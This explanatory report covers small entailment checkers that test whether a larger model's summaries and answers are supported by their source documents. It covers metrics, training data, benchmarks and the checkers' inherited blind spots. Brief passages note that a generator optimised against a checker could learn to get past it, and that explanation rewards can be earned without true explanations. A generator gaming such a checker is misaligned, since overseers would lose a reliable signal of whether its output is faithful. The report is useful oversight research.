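# Using small entailment checkers to verify the faithfulness of more capable generators

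## What does an entailment checker check, and why put a small one over a larger model?

An entailment checker is a language model that reads a source document and a statement and estimates whether the document supports the statement. Developers use checkers to test text that should be based on a source, such as summaries, answers with citations, and chatbot replies that draw on retrieved web pages. The model that writes the text, called the generator, is often much larger than the checker. Small checkers have between a few hundred million and about eight billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

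Better generators still need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper on a commercial checking system that its two authors sell, cites a public leaderboard from October 2026. The latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on that leaderboard hallucinated at rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent when summarising a supplied text. Using a small model to catch those errors is one case of a wider problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. Grounded text is convenient for studying this problem because the evidence is in the supplied text, and people can usually settle a dispute by reading it.

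*TRUE* (2022), a survey of methods for measuring whether text is consistent with its source, contains a news item that is a good test case. The item, slightly shortened, reads: Phyllis Schlafly, a leading US conservative, has died at home in Missouri, aged 92. Here are three claims a generator might make after reading it.

| Claim | Relation to the document | What a checker should return |
|---|---|---|
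| Schlafly died in Missouri. | The document supports it | Supported |
| Schlafly died at the age of 87. | The document contradicts it | Not supported |
| Schlafly campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment. | The document is silent | Not supported |

The wrong age comes from a real machine-written summary. The claim about the Equal Rights Amendment is true, but it can't be inferred from the news item. A checker should still reject it, because its job is to test whether the document supports the claim.

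### Entailment, faithfulness and factuality

A document entails a claim when a reader would accept the claim as true according to the document. This sense of entailment is looser than the older one in logic, and it spread through a research contest. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2005) collected pairs of short texts and asked competing systems to decide whether a person could infer the second from the first, counting very probable inferences as entailment. For example, one text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. Annotators agreed that it entailed his death in 1993, although in theory he might have been wounded and died the following year.

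Defining entailment as strict logical implication would give odd results, as *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) shows with a series of counterexamples. A self-contradictory text logically implies every statement. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, since borders can move, yet every reader makes the inference. Under the paper's own definition, a text entails a claim if a typical human reader would be justified in inferring what the claim asserts from what the text asserts. A reader may therefore use background knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, to get from the text to the claim, but that knowledge cannot replace the text. The boundary is blurry, so even careful annotators will sometimes disagree.

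Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Checkers of generated text usually treat the last two as one category. A summary should contain only what its source entails, so Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, counted both contradictions and information that was not in the article as errors.

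A faithful output is supported by its grounding document, the source text it is supposed to rest on, while a factual output is true about the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured the difference in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the article, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from outside it. One article described a party choosing its candidate for mayor of London without naming the year of the election. The journalist's own summary added "2016", which was correct but unfaithful. Over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so for the systems of 2020, lack of support was a good sign that content was false. It is probably a less reliable sign now, since even in that study the models with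 more pretraining had a larger share of true additions.

Researchers disagree about how to treat statements that are true but not supported by the source. Maynez and colleagues would allow them where they make a better summary. *TRUE* counts them as errors because deciding whether a statement is true in the world depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while whether a given text supports it is a better-defined question. The strict rule also suits a small checker, which has learned fewer facts than the generator and so can't be relied on to judge facts outside the document.

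### From a document and a claim to a verdict

A checker is a function M that takes a document D and a claim c and returns a score p between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that D supports c. The checker accepts the claim if p is greater than a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) sets t at 0.5. In the example that accompanies its released code, the document describes students gathering in a library to study for final exams. The claim that they are preparing for an examination scores 0.98, and the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.007. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances (unfaithful claims that the checker passes) but makes the checker reject more faithful claims.

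Real outputs run to many sentences, so the checker runs inside a pipeline. The pipeline usually begins by splitting the output into claims, either whole sentences or smaller statements. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence saying that some airlines call weather and labor problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". The sentence contains four separate statements. In the source interview, the expert agrees with the airlines about weather and disputes only the point about labor, so the statement that experts disagree about weather is unsupported. A checker that evaluates the sentence as a whole can easily miss this error.

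Next, the pipeline replaces pronouns and other references in each claim with the names they stand for, so that the claim can be understood on its own. Researchers call this decontextualization. Short answers need more rewriting, because "Ted Danson" is not a statement that a text could support. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, combined the question and answer into a sentence saying that Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. Their NLI model rejected it. The answer was right, but the passage introduced Danson's character without identifying him as the villain.

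The checker then scores each claim. If there are several documents, the pipeline keeps the claim's highest score, since one supporting document is enough. Falke and colleagues likewise kept the highest score, but compared each claim with single sentences of the source. This suits models trained on sentence pairs but fails whenever the support is spread over two sentences.

Not every pipeline needs to split sentences into smaller statements or resolve references. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points, helped some specialised checkers and hurt others, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Resolving references brought no gain on the same benchmark, though according to the paper, it should matter elsewhere. Splitting also shows a human reviewer which part of a sentence failed.

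Last comes aggregation, the rule that turns the claim scores p₁ to pₙ into one score for the whole text. Two rules are common:

- Mean: S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Minimum: S = the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Suppose a summary's four claims score 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes if the scores are combined by their mean (0.73) and fails if they are combined by their minimum (0.04). Under the mean, a single fabrication matters less as the text grows. Twenty claims still average 0.95 when one scores 0 and the rest score 1. Under the minimum, a long text can fail even when every claim is faithful. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of faithful claims, independently from claim to claim, a fully faithful text of twenty claims passes only about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). Falke and colleagues in effect used both rules in one study. They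 ranked summaries by the mean of the model's scores, but counted a summary as incorrect if human annotators had labeled even one of its sentences incorrect.

### How to score the checker itself

Researchers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Plain accuracy is misleading because most generated claims are faithful. By Hobbs and Hinson's count, the news-summary portion of LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark, contains 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones. A checker that accepted every claim would be right about 90 percent of the time without catching any of the unsupported ones.

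Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two rates, the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts, or false acceptances. A checker that accepts everything scores 100 percent on supported claims and 0 percent on unsupported ones, which averages to 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

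Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, makes a similar correction. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of claims the checker put in the class that belong there) and recall (the fraction of claims belonging to the class that the checker put there). On the same news summaries, the accept-everything checker has an F1 of 0.95 for supported claims and 0 for unsupported ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

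AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

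Those four claims also show that balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts one unsupported claim. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts none but rejects one supported claim. Balanced accuracy is 75 percent in both cases. In a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson found two models within a point of each other on balanced accuracy, but one accepted 32 percent of the unsupported claims and the other about 20 percent. For oversight, the rate of false acceptances usually matters more than balanced accuracy.

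### Why use a small model

The most obvious reason to use a small checker is cost, because checking even a short text can take many calls. *MiniCheck* estimates that a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 small statements, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. In 2024, that paper's best checker, with 770 million parameters, processed a test set of 13,000 claims for $0.24 of computing time, while GPT-4 cost $107. Prices and models have changed since then, but a wide gap remains. Hobbs and Hinson describe a 2026 experiment by Onofri and Di Pietro in which a panel of ten open models, each with four to nine billion parameters, did the work for about 1/64 of a frontier model's price, with balanced accuracy about 2.9 points lower.

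Small checkers are fast because of their size and often their design. A classifier reads the pair once and returns a number, whereas an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to do the checking, may write out an argument first. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a small checker, with one billion parameters, that also writes out its reasoning, trading some speed for accuracy.

Independence from the generator is a weaker reason to choose a small checker than it first appears. A generator that misread a document may misread it again when checking its own summary, and models tend to favour text from their own family. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes adding a Llama judge beside a Qwen one for this reason, but both judges were large, so the example supports mixing families more than using a small model.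 Small checkers can also inherit the blind spots of large models, because GPT-4 wrote much of the training data for *MiniCheck*. Hobbs and Hinson cite somewhat better evidence from another 2026 experiment, in which a specialised model and a frontier model were equally accurate on 495 claims but made different errors, so a second opinion could add information.

For oversight, the most important reason to use a small checker is that checking is easier than generating. To write a good summary, a model has to find what matters in a long document, condense it, phrase it well, and get every sentence right. The checker only has to decide whether the evidence it is given supports a finished claim. It doesn't have to choose content or wording, and under the strict definition of faithfulness it needs little knowledge of the world.

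The definition of entailment also helps small checkers. Korman and colleagues consider a set of axioms that logically imply a theorem, but only through a long and difficult proof. A typical reader would not infer the theorem, so the axioms do not entail it in the relevant sense. This limits the task's difficulty to roughly what an ordinary careful reader can follow, even as generators improve. The drawback is that a strong generator should fail the check when it draws a correct but hard conclusion from its source.

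Even if checking a summary is easier than writing one, it can still be hard for a small model. To check the airline sentence, the model has to work out what a speaker concedes from a sarcastic remark in an interview. The comparison also assumes that the generator is optimised only to summarise well, and it may not hold if the generator is optimised to get past the checker.

### Measuring, filtering and rewarding

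Checkers have three uses. The first is to measure how faithful a generator is. Vectara, which publishes the leaderboard of hallucination rates, has each model summarise a fixed set of articles, scores the summaries with its own checker and counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The published rate therefore includes the checker's mistakes as well as the generator's. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers later introduced a judge built on a large model, citing the limitations of existing detectors.

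Filtering means using the score to decide which outputs a user sees, or which examples go into a training set. Falke and colleagues tried an early version in 2019, after finding that about a quarter of the news summaries from two leading systems of the time contained errors. They generated 100 candidate summaries per article and used an NLI model to select the one it scored as best supported. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 percent, partly because the models gave high scores to claims that shared words with the source. Given a source sentence about a house "built for" a former prime minister and now open for inspection, all five models they tested gave a score of at least 96 percent to the claim that the house was built for inspection. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, got better results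 by training a checker for the task on sentences from source documents that they had altered by rule.

When the checker's score is used as a reward, the generator is trained to produce outputs that the checker scores highly. Researchers had already used NLI in training summarisers in two 2018 papers, before the filtering experiment, but, as Falke and colleagues noted, they did not test whether the summaries became more correct. A false acceptance does the most damage in this role. In measurement it shifts an average, and in filtering it lets one bad claim reach a reader, but in training the generator is rewarded for the claim and becomes more likely to write others like it.

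## How are small checkers built and trained?

Developers usually build a small checker by training an existing language model further on examples, each with a document, a claim and a label (supported or unsupported). Many checkers start from the same few models, so much of the difference in quality comes from the training examples. *MiniCheck* reports tests in which an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million NLI examples did far worse than a checker about a thirtieth of its size trained on 35,000 better-chosen ones.

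The designs from before 2025 are outdated but still worth knowing, because later checkers reuse their parts and, in some cases, their data.

### From sentences to documents, 2021 to 2023

NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while a news article has dozens of sentences. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on such pairs failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one of their examples, a document supports only two of a summary's three sentences, but an NLI model given both full texts assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment.

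Their method, also called SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. A document with M sentences and a summary with N sentences give a matrix of M × N scores. For the same example, with four document sentences and three summary sentences, the scores are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
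| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, which is the strongest support from any single document sentence, and averages these scores: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, the score would be 0.985. The column for that sentence also shows a reader where the problem is.

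One mistaken NLI score can set the maximum of a column, so Laban and colleagues built a second version that uses all the scores. It sorts each column into a histogram. With five bins, the first column becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], meaning two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. A small layer multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to score the sentence. The actual version has 50 bins, and 10,000 of the rule-altered examples from Kryściński and colleagues were enough to train it. It was about two points more accurate than the simpler version, but a user can no longer trace a low score to particular sentences.

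Splitting the texts into sentences mattered less when the NLI model had better training data. With a model trained on an ordinary dataset, the simpler version's balanced accuracy rose from 56 percent on whole texts to 70 percent on sentence pairs. When Laban and colleagues used a model that had also trained on VitaminC, accuracy was 72 percent either way. VitaminC is built from edits to Wikipedia, and many of its claims fit one version of a passage but conflict with the other, so the model has to detect small differences.

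The alternative is to give the model the whole document, which can also catch support spread over several sentences. *TRUE* did this in 2022 with T5, a Google language model whose 11 billion parameters make it larger than what this report counts as small. The researchers trained it on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool existing NLI models. The model could read up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Its accuracy dropped on documents longer than 200 tokens but held up fairly well even beyond 500.

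Subtle errors were a bigger weakness. In one case, a chatbot called "philately" a French word, although according to the source passage it is the English version of a French word. The T5 model, SummaC and a third leading method all misjudged the reply. A smaller T5 with the same training did worse overall, which suggested at the time that good checking might need a big model.

In 2023, Zha, Yang and colleagues released AlignScore, which returned to a small model, with 355 million parameters, and trained it on far more data. According to *MiniCheck*, the training set had 4.7 million examples from NLI, question answering, fact verification, summarisation and other tasks. AlignScore splits the document at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words and compares each summary sentence with every chunk. Like the simpler SummaC, it takes the highest score for each sentence and then averages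 these scores. A chunk can hold several related sentences, but the checker can't combine evidence from different chunks. Many later checkers kept this arrangement and have the same limitation.

### MiniCheck's synthetic examples, 2024

By 2024, checkers could read a few paragraphs at a time, but they tended to overlook one fact among several in a sentence and had trouble combining evidence from different sentences. *MiniCheck* used new training data to address both faults. Real errors are expensive to annotate, and researchers were already using most of the labelled ones for testing. Earlier synthetic data relied on rules such as swapping names or negating sentences, which imitate the mistakes of older summarisers. The team therefore had GPT-4 write examples from scratch, in two ways.

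The claim-to-document pipeline starts with about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it together but not singly.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words, without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. The fact that depended on the sentence should now lack support, and so should the claim.
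5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts in every possible combination to make further claims, and the pipeline pairs them with both kinds of document.

Step 4 creates a hard negative, an unsupported example that closely resembles a supported one. One claim was that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. In the supporting document, the stadium held 1,500 spectators before a renovation doubled its capacity, so a reader has to combine the two facts to get 3,000. The hard negative gives the original 1,500 but leaves out the doubling.

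| Claim | Document with the doubling | Document without it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 members of the caravan were staying at the stadium. | Supported | Supported |
| The stadium has a capacity of 3,000. | Supported | Unsupported |
| Both facts in one sentence | Supported | Unsupported |

The number 3,000 appears in neither document, so a model can't get the labels right by looking for it. Shared words misled the NLI models of Falke and colleagues. The table also shows why the pipeline merges facts. A claim with k facts yields 2ᵏ − 1 combinations. If the document lacks support for one fact, the 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations that include it are unsupported, and the rest are supported. The same document thus appears with both labels, and the model has to check every fact in a claim to tell the supported combinations from the unsupported ones.

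Leaving out a sentence often doesn't remove the support, because another sentence implies the same thing. GPT-4 therefore checked whether the fact still followed from the remaining sentence of its pair and the claim's other facts. In 53 percent of cases, the intended negative still supported the claim, so the team discarded it.

Documents written by GPT-4 don't look quite like real ones. The document-to-claim pipeline therefore starts from about 300 news articles:

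1. The pipeline cuts an article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each summary into facts and merges them into further claims, as before.
3. The pipeline deletes each sentence of the chunk in turn, and GPT-4 judges which facts the remaining text still supports. A merged claim counts as supported only if all of its facts do.
4. GPT-4 also judges the facts against the article's other two chunks. Articles repeat important information in different words, so these chunks sometimes support a fact less directly.

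Together the two pipelines produced only 14,000 examples. For two of its three models, the team added 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI, choosing ones that had fooled the models they were written against. The third model was AlignScore, which improved after further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples, a set less than 0.3 percent the size of its earlier training data. The largest model, with 770 million parameters, outputs "1" for a supported claim and "0" for an unsupported one, and its score is the probability of "1".

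All three models also did better when they were trained on the examples with real news text last, probably because this kept them from adapting too closely to GPT-4's documents.

The elaborate procedure seems to have been necessary. For comparison, the team trained models on simpler data, made by asking GPT-4 to write a supporting document and then alter it, or to insert errors into correct summaries. These models didn't learn to combine sentences or check every fact, and one did worse than chance on new examples from the claim-to-document pipeline.

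A later version of MiniCheck has seven billion parameters and was trained partly on synthetic data written by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that it was trained on 14,000 examples from Adversarial NLI and 21,000 synthetic ones. The 2024 models used 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI and 14,000 synthetic ones.

### Longer chains of evidence, 2025

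Many real claims take more steps to check than MiniCheck's examples do. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with context graphs, which represent a document as entities, such as people and places, joined by relations that the document states. A claim's number of hops is the number of connected relations behind it. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71 percent of the claims needed only one hop, compared with 43 to 51 percent of claims that six language models had written for summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The comparison covers only supported claims, since an unsupported one may have no path in the graph, and it relies on GPT-4o to extract the graphs correctly.

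The researchers train their checker, FactCG, on claims built from such graphs. GPT-4o extracts the graph from a document, and a program picks a chain of three or four relations. GPT-4o then writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. To make the hard negative, the program picks one relation at random and GPT-4o removes it from the document. Suppose a document says that Ana founded a company, that she studied at a university, and that the university is in Porto. The claim might be that the company's founder, Ana, studied at that university in Porto. If GPT-4o removes the relation between Ana and the university, the document no longer supports the claim, though it can still contain every name.

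This method produced about 2,000 examples. Another 14,600 came from two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and Musique, whose questions require information from several passages. GPT-4o turned each question and its answer into a statement. The HotpotQA negatives again came from deleting a relation, and the Musique negatives came from questions that the supplied text could not answer. The researchers added all these examples to MiniCheck's training data and used the same underlying models, so any difference between the two checkers should come mostly from the added data.

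In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 decides many of the labels. In FactCG's new examples, the label follows from how the researchers made the example, so a document counts as supporting the claim unless a relation was deleted from it. Lei and colleagues argue that the checker is then no longer limited by a large model's judgement. But this also removes a safeguard, since more than half of MiniCheck's intended negatives turned out to support the claim, and only GPT-4's check caught them. If GPT-4o misses a second mention of a deleted relation in one of FactCG's documents, the example keeps the wrong label.

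A filter on the HotpotQA examples could make this worse. To keep only difficult cases, the researchers dropped every example where an older NLI model's prediction matched the label. The filter therefore also keeps mislabelled examples that the older model classified correctly.

To test whether FactCG connects pieces of evidence, Lei and colleagues took Wikipedia claims that need at least two sentences of support. They deleted sentences so that no complete set of evidence remained, then ran the checkers again. A checker that had relied on the full evidence should change its verdict to unsupported. AlignScore did so for only 18 percent of the claims it had correctly accepted, compared with 34 to 38 percent for versions of MiniCheck and 45 to 54 percent for versions of FactCG. Training on hard negatives helps, but FactCG still accepted about half of the claims when their evidence was incomplete.

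### Checkers that write out their reasoning, 2025

The checkers described so far return only a score. ClearCheck, an eight-billion-parameter checker that Seo and colleagues built, can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

Part of the checker's training data comes from a loop that links Wikipedia articles. For example, Llama 3.1 405B starts from an article about computers and extracts the fact that computers can execute programs. It then generates the question "What is a computer program?", retrieves the article on that subject and writes an answer. After several rounds, it composes a statement from the facts it has collected, each of which has a supporting document. To create negative examples, where the documents don't support the statement, the pipeline removes some of the documents or changes details in the statement. The researchers combined 25,200 of these examples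 with 57,000 from Adversarial NLI.

Llama 3.1 405B also acted as the teacher, supplying two responses to each example, a bare verdict and a verdict preceded by reasoning. The small model learned to reproduce both. If D is the document, c the claim, y the verdict and r the written reasoning, training minimises the average of two losses:

L = ½ × [−log P(y | D, c) − log P(r, y | D, c)]

Each term is large when the model gives low probability to the teacher's response. At run time, the user chooses whether the checker reasons first.

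ClearCheck was equally accurate whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But when Seo and colleagues trained a version on verdicts alone, it scored about three points lower on macro-F1. Training on written reasoning therefore seems to help, even if the checker later skips it. This is convenient for oversight at scale, because a developer can run the faster mode, without reasoning, on everything and ask for reasoning only where a person will read it. Because accuracy was the same in both modes, it is also unclear how much the verdict depends on the reasoning the checker writes.

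FaithLens, another eight-billion-parameter model, goes further and is rewarded for useful explanations. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, began with documents and claims from existing training sets. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large Chinese reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning, a separate explanation and a verdict for each pair. Three filters then decided which examples to keep:

- **Label correctness.** The filter drops an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the label in the original dataset.
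- **Explanation quality.** The small model computes how likely it finds the correct label, first without the explanation and then with it. The example stays only if the explanation makes the correct label more likely.
- **Diversity.** The researchers group the examples by meaning and take the most central one from each group as a test case. They then show the small model a candidate example as a demonstration. The candidate stays if it makes the correct label more likely on at least half of the test cases.

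The diversity filter is partly meant to correct a problem caused by the label filter. Si and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the examples DeepSeek gets right can leave too many easy ones.

After training on the filtered data, FaithLens goes through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model writes a group of answers for each document and claim, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others in the group. The reward is a sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

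R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

The first part is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and the last is 1 if the answer has the required layout. The explanation scores 1 if a "novice" model, Llama 3.1 8B without any special training, gives the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

This reward is a clever way to score free text without human graders, but it measures how useful an explanation is to the novice, not whether it is true. The novice can see the document and may get an easy claim right regardless of the explanation, so FaithLens could earn two points out of three with a wrong verdict. An explanation that just stated the right answer might also earn the point, even if it cited the wrong sentence as evidence. Si and colleagues need the explanation to help people find errors, and the reward only partly measures that.

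### Blind spots inherited from large models

A checker trained on data that a large model wrote and labelled partly learns that model's idea of what counts as support.

The labels on synthetic examples are imperfect. For *MiniCheck*, three of the researchers labelled 80 of these examples without seeing the existing labels, then settled their disagreements. The pipelines' labels matched the agreed labels about 80 percent of the time, while each researcher's initial labels matched them 85 to 88 percent of the time. Many of the disputed cases were matters of judgement. In one, the claim was that a woman lived with James Ballard, and later married him, in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The document mentioned only that the couple lived there after their marriage.

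Consistent labelling mistakes are more harmful than scattered ones, which do limited damage because they don't all train the checker to make the same error. If GPT-4 regularly accepted that someone who lived in a village had also married there, the checker would learn to accept that inference too, and more examples from GPT-4 would reinforce the error. *MiniCheck* reduces this risk by asking GPT-4 to judge short texts, where it makes fewer errors, and by adding human-written examples from Adversarial NLI.

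The document-to-claim pipeline treats GPT-4's one-sentence summaries as faithful to the chunks they summarise. This is usually right for such short texts, but when it's wrong, a real GPT-4 hallucination, probably a subtle one, enters the training data labelled "supported".

The way researchers make negatives may also leave gaps. Most of the synthetic negatives in MiniCheck and FactCG are documents with a piece of evidence missing. But generators also misread evidence that is present, as in the airline interview, where the summary missed what the expert had conceded. A checker trained on these negatives could therefore be worse at catching misread evidence than missing evidence. ClearCheck's altered details partly address this.

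Errors can also pass from one checker to the next. FactCG trains on MiniCheck's data as well as its own, and FaithLens draws on FactCG's training sets. FaithLens's label filter probably removes many of GPT-4's mistakes, since DeepSeek will disagree with some of them, but it misses mistakes that both models make. The filter also discards examples where the label is right and DeepSeek is wrong, which could have taught the small model to do better than its teacher.

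A small checker can outperform its teacher, the model that wrote its training data. One version of FactCG scored higher on average than GPT-4o, which had written its new examples, and Lei and colleagues credit the labels that don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement. But a checker with a higher average score may still share some of its teacher's blind spots. To find them, researchers would have to compare the two models' mistakes claim by claim and test whether they coincide more often than chance would predict. Shared mistakes would matter most when the generator comes from the same family as the teacher, because the generator might then make the errors that the checker has learned to accept.

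## How accurate are small checkers compared with large models?

On average, the best small checkers score about as well as large models prompted without examples. They fall behind when the large model's prompt includes a few worked examples, and they do much worse on claims that need calculation or several steps of inference. Most of this evidence comes from one collection of test data, and a fair number of its labels are wrong.

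### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

*MiniCheck* introduced this collection, LLM-AggreFact, in 2024 by combining ten existing datasets. Each example has one or more documents, a claim and a human label.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 24% |
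| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, checked against the pages they cite | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning towards an answer | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Small statements taken from chatbot answers | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 20% |
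| LFQA | Long answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions | 41% |

In the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, people wrote the claims in the WiCE dataset, and models wrote the claims in the others. The benchmark excludes datasets in which models were told to make errors, because such errors look unnatural. Its public ranking, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, has since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers, summaries and descriptions of data that models wrote from supplied text.

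Several of the original datasets had a middle label for partly supported claims. LLM-AggreFact merges it with "unsupported", so a sentence with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is entirely made up.

A model's score is the average of its balanced accuracies across the datasets, so small datasets count as much as large ones. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims in its test set, so accepting one more of them lowers a checker's balanced accuracy on that dataset by 0.88 points. ExpertQA has about 740, so the same mistake lowers balanced accuracy there by 0.07 points.

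In 2024, the 770-million-parameter version of *MiniCheck* scored 74.7 and GPT-4 scored 75.3, but GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much. The claim that a small checker can match GPT-4 comes from this result. The gaps were larger on individual datasets, with the small checker seven points ahead on ClaimVerify and eight behind on WiCE. No model scored above 60 on ExpertQA, where 50 is chance, which might have raised doubts about the labels as well as the models. The later seven-billion-parameter version reached the top of the public ranking with 77.4, according to *Bespoke MiniCheck*, the documentation from its developer, Bespoke Labs. The large models it beat, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

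### What happened when researchers cleaned the labels

Seo and colleagues tested how much these rankings depend on bad labels. They also added three harder datasets to the eleven. SciFact has scientific claims and paper abstracts, HoVer has claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench includes financial tables and structured data.

The researchers first had a language model discard claims that can't be checked without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42 percent of the examples. In samples of 100 claims per dataset, the filter removed 85 from RAGTruth and 6 from REVEAL. After they also dropped claims that copied the document and balanced the labels, they had 1,749 examples. These are cleaner than the claims a checker is given in real use, since real outputs contain many sentences that begin with "this" or "it".

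Four large models then judged every example and explained their reasoning. In about 40 percent of cases, at least one disagreed with the human label. Three other LLM judges assessed the reasoning in those cases, and 344 examples passed all three. Two of the paper's authors read each of these, spending about four minutes per example. They initially agreed on only 52.4 percent, and reviewed many of the rest to separate slips from real disagreement. They finally classed 117 examples as mislabeled, 159 as ambiguous, and 68 as errors by the large model.

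The corrected examples became a benchmark called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones became a separate set called GrayFacts. Before the cleaning, MiniCheck 7B ranked second of nine models with a macro-F1 of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 72.7. Every model scored higher on ClearFacts, but MiniCheck rose only to 81.2 and dropped to fifth, while o1 rose to 85.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both times.

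The direction of the label errors probably explains much of this. The cleaning cut the number of unsupported claims from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported claims grew slightly. Many claims that annotators had marked as unsupported were therefore either supported or debatable, and a strict checker had been scored as correct for rejecting them. MiniCheck is strict, accepting 56 percent of the GrayFacts claims, while GPT-4o, prompted without examples, accepted between 83 and 91 percent in each of the four main categories of ambiguity.

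The new ranking also calls for caution, because the way ClearFacts was built could favour large models. The researchers used four large models to select which labels people would review, so a wrong label that all four agreed with stayed in. The annotators saw a model's reasoning before they decided, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help. The ranking leaves out those four models but includes o1, which comes from the same company as two of them.

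On GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9 against the original labels. Seo and colleagues suggest that different benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. But an example could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were almost guaranteed to score low.

The second finding depends less on the cleaning. When Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), 11 of the 12 large and mid-sized models they tested improved. With examples, o1 scored 88.7 on ClearFacts, the best result in the study. The choice of examples hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets. Even on the original labels, o1 with examples scored 84.6 on the LLM-AggreFact part of the data, compared with 81.6 for MiniCheck.

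Some of the improvement from adding examples to the prompt probably comes from learning how strictly the benchmarks label claims. With examples, GPT-4o accepted only 56 to 67 percent of the claims in each main category of GrayFacts, much closer to MiniCheck's rate. The examples also helped o1 more on the original labels (7.3 points) than on the corrected ones (5.5 points).

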